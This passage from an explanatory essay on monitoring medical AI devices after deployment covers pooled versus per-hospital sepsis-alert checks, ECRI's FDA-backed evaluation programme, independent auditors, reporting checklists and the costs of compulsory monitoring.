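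$$T = \frac{n}{k\,m}\ \text{months.}$$

Suppose 20 small hospitals use the same version of a sepsis alert, and each has two sepsis cases a month. The alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% at every hospital.

| | Each hospital checks alone | The 20 hospitals pool their cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases available to each check per month | 2 | 40 |
| Time to collect 109 cases | 4.5 years | 2.7 months |
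| Additional missed cases in all 20 hospitals by then | about 218 | about 11 |
| Time spent reviewing records, per hospital | 420 hours | 21 hours |

But pooling can hide a fault at one hospital. Suppose a broken data feed cuts sensitivity to 40% at one of the 20 hospitals while the others stay at 80%. Pooled sensitivity falls only to 78%, and detecting that drop would take about 2,500 cases, or more than five years. The affected hospital could detect its own decline with ten cases, which it would see in five months.

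The organisers should therefore also check each hospital separately. If a hospital raises an alarm whenever the model finds five or fewer of ten cases, a model that is working properly has a 3% chance of causing a false alarm. With 20 hospitals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50% per round, so an alarm at one hospital should lead to a closer look rather than to automatically withdrawing the model. Checking for missing inputs would reveal a broken feed much sooner.

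Hospitals also have to agree on what counts as sepsis. If some use billing codes and others use clinical criteria, a change in which hospitals report data can look like a change in the model's performance.

### ECRI's plan with the FDA

In August 2026, ECRI (2026) began accepting reports of errors by AI tools through its long-standing network for reporting device problems. It noted that no central system in healthcare tracks how often these tools are wrong or how often their errors reach patients. Voluntary reports to the network can't supply those rates.

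ECRI's newer project could make monitoring happen. On 18 November, Schabacker announced that ECRI had a contract with the FDA to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use and was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) said it would recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data on devices they use, and publish the results on a website with performance dashboards. It would also test selected devices itself.

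This arrangement addresses several of the obstacles, because ECRI doesn't sell the devices and can combine data from many hospitals. Its value will depend on decisions that ECRI had not announced by December. It hadn't said which of the more than 1,600 AI devices with FDA authorisation it would track, or who would establish the true outcomes. Counts of alerts and overrides are easy to collect but wouldn't show how many cases a device missed. It is also unclear whether the public will see results by version and by hospital, and whether anyone will have to act when a device gets worse.

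The hospitals will be volunteers, so the data may show devices performing better than they do at hospitals with fewer staff. If the 12 months begin only after recruitment ends, the analysis can't be complete before spring 2028. By then, developers may have replaced some of the device versions it covers.

### Independent evaluators

Palmieri and colleagues ask why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation. Hospitals don't re-examine every doctor's basic competence, because state licensing agencies have already done so. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of private laboratories that would test AI models for hospitals. The Biden administration supported this approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. The concern is that a private group with many industry members could entrench the dominant companies and become an unofficial regulator.

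Central testing makes sense for faults that are the same everywhere, such as data leakage or a model's reliance on chest drains. It can't show whether a particular hospital's blood results arrive in time, so hospitals also need to do their own monitoring, just as they supervise surgeons who are already licensed.

Who pays the evaluator matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluators do different work, but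 those that depend on developers for business would have a similar conflict of interest.

### Reporting rules for researchers

Journals can influence the evidence that hospitals see before they buy. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomised trials of AI, researchers should state which version they tested, how they handled unusable inputs and what errors the model made. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers studies that develop or test prediction models.

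Compliance with reporting guidelines varies. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 and found that the typical paper reported about 39% of the relevant items on TRIPOD+AI's predecessor. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 trials and found that they typically reported 90% of the CONSORT-AI items.

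The checklist may deserve little of the credit, because only ten of the 65 trial reports mentioned using it and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Researchers often left out details such as the model's version and whether others could access it. A hospital needs the version to know whether a trial tested the product it is about to buy.

Such rules mostly improve disclosure, since researchers who tested a model at a single hospital can comply by saying so. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, also requires papers to include a checklist with a question about error bars, but authors can answer "no" without automatic rejection. A checklist can change practice if researchers read it while planning a study, or if editors reject papers that lack an essential test. Neither journals nor conferences can make anyone monitor a product after publication.

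### The case against compulsory monitoring

The most obvious objection is cost. Paragon Health Institute's *A Safety Proposal for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from a think tank that favours market-based policies, warns that expensive remedies would widen the gap between rich health systems and rural hospitals. The survey figures support this concern, since independent hospitals already do much less checking. If each hospital had to monitor all its models alone, some would give up useful ones.

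Fixed costs also favour large developers. If the required evaluation costs $500,000 a year, a company with 500 customers pays $1,000 per customer and a company with five pays $100,000. A better product from the small company might never reach hospitals. Regulators can limit this advantage by funding shared evaluations and requiring less for low-risk uses. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI similarly advise hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

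Paragon proposes a voluntary alternative. Software would compare each patient's data with the data used to train and test the device, and warn the doctor about unusual patients. The doctor would get the warning immediately, without waiting for patients' outcomes, and developers could keep their training data confidential. But this method can't detect a model that has begun to fail on ordinary-looking patients. In the runway experiment, a simple monitor for unfamiliar inputs also barely reduced the error rate among the pictures it accepted. Paragon proposes combining the method with targeted surveillance after sale.

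Pooling data puts privacy at risk. Hospitals can reduce that risk by sharing counts, such as "version 3, 20 cases, 15 found", instead of records. But even counts can identify people if a small town's hospital has two cases in a month, and counts alone don't let anyone verify the diagnoses. Chatbot conversations are even harder to make anonymous.

Compulsory monitoring could also delay useful models if each hospital had to build its own monitoring system first. Letting hospitals use a model as soon as they join a registry would avoid most of the delay, if the registry already exists.

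It is harder to prevent hospitals from claiming to monitor without doing it. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 35% weren't sure whether they had encountered a wrong or misleading AI output in the past year. That fits poorly with the 79% of hospitals that report monitoring at least a few predictive models, although the two surveys covered different people and tools. Even more hospitals would report monitoring if accreditation or payment depended on what they reported.

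Inspectors can test such claims by rechecking a random sample of records. Suppose a hospital reports that its alert misses 20% of sepsis cases, and an inspector finds that it missed 12 of the 30 cases in the sample. If the hospital's figure were right, a result that bad would occur less than 1% of the time.
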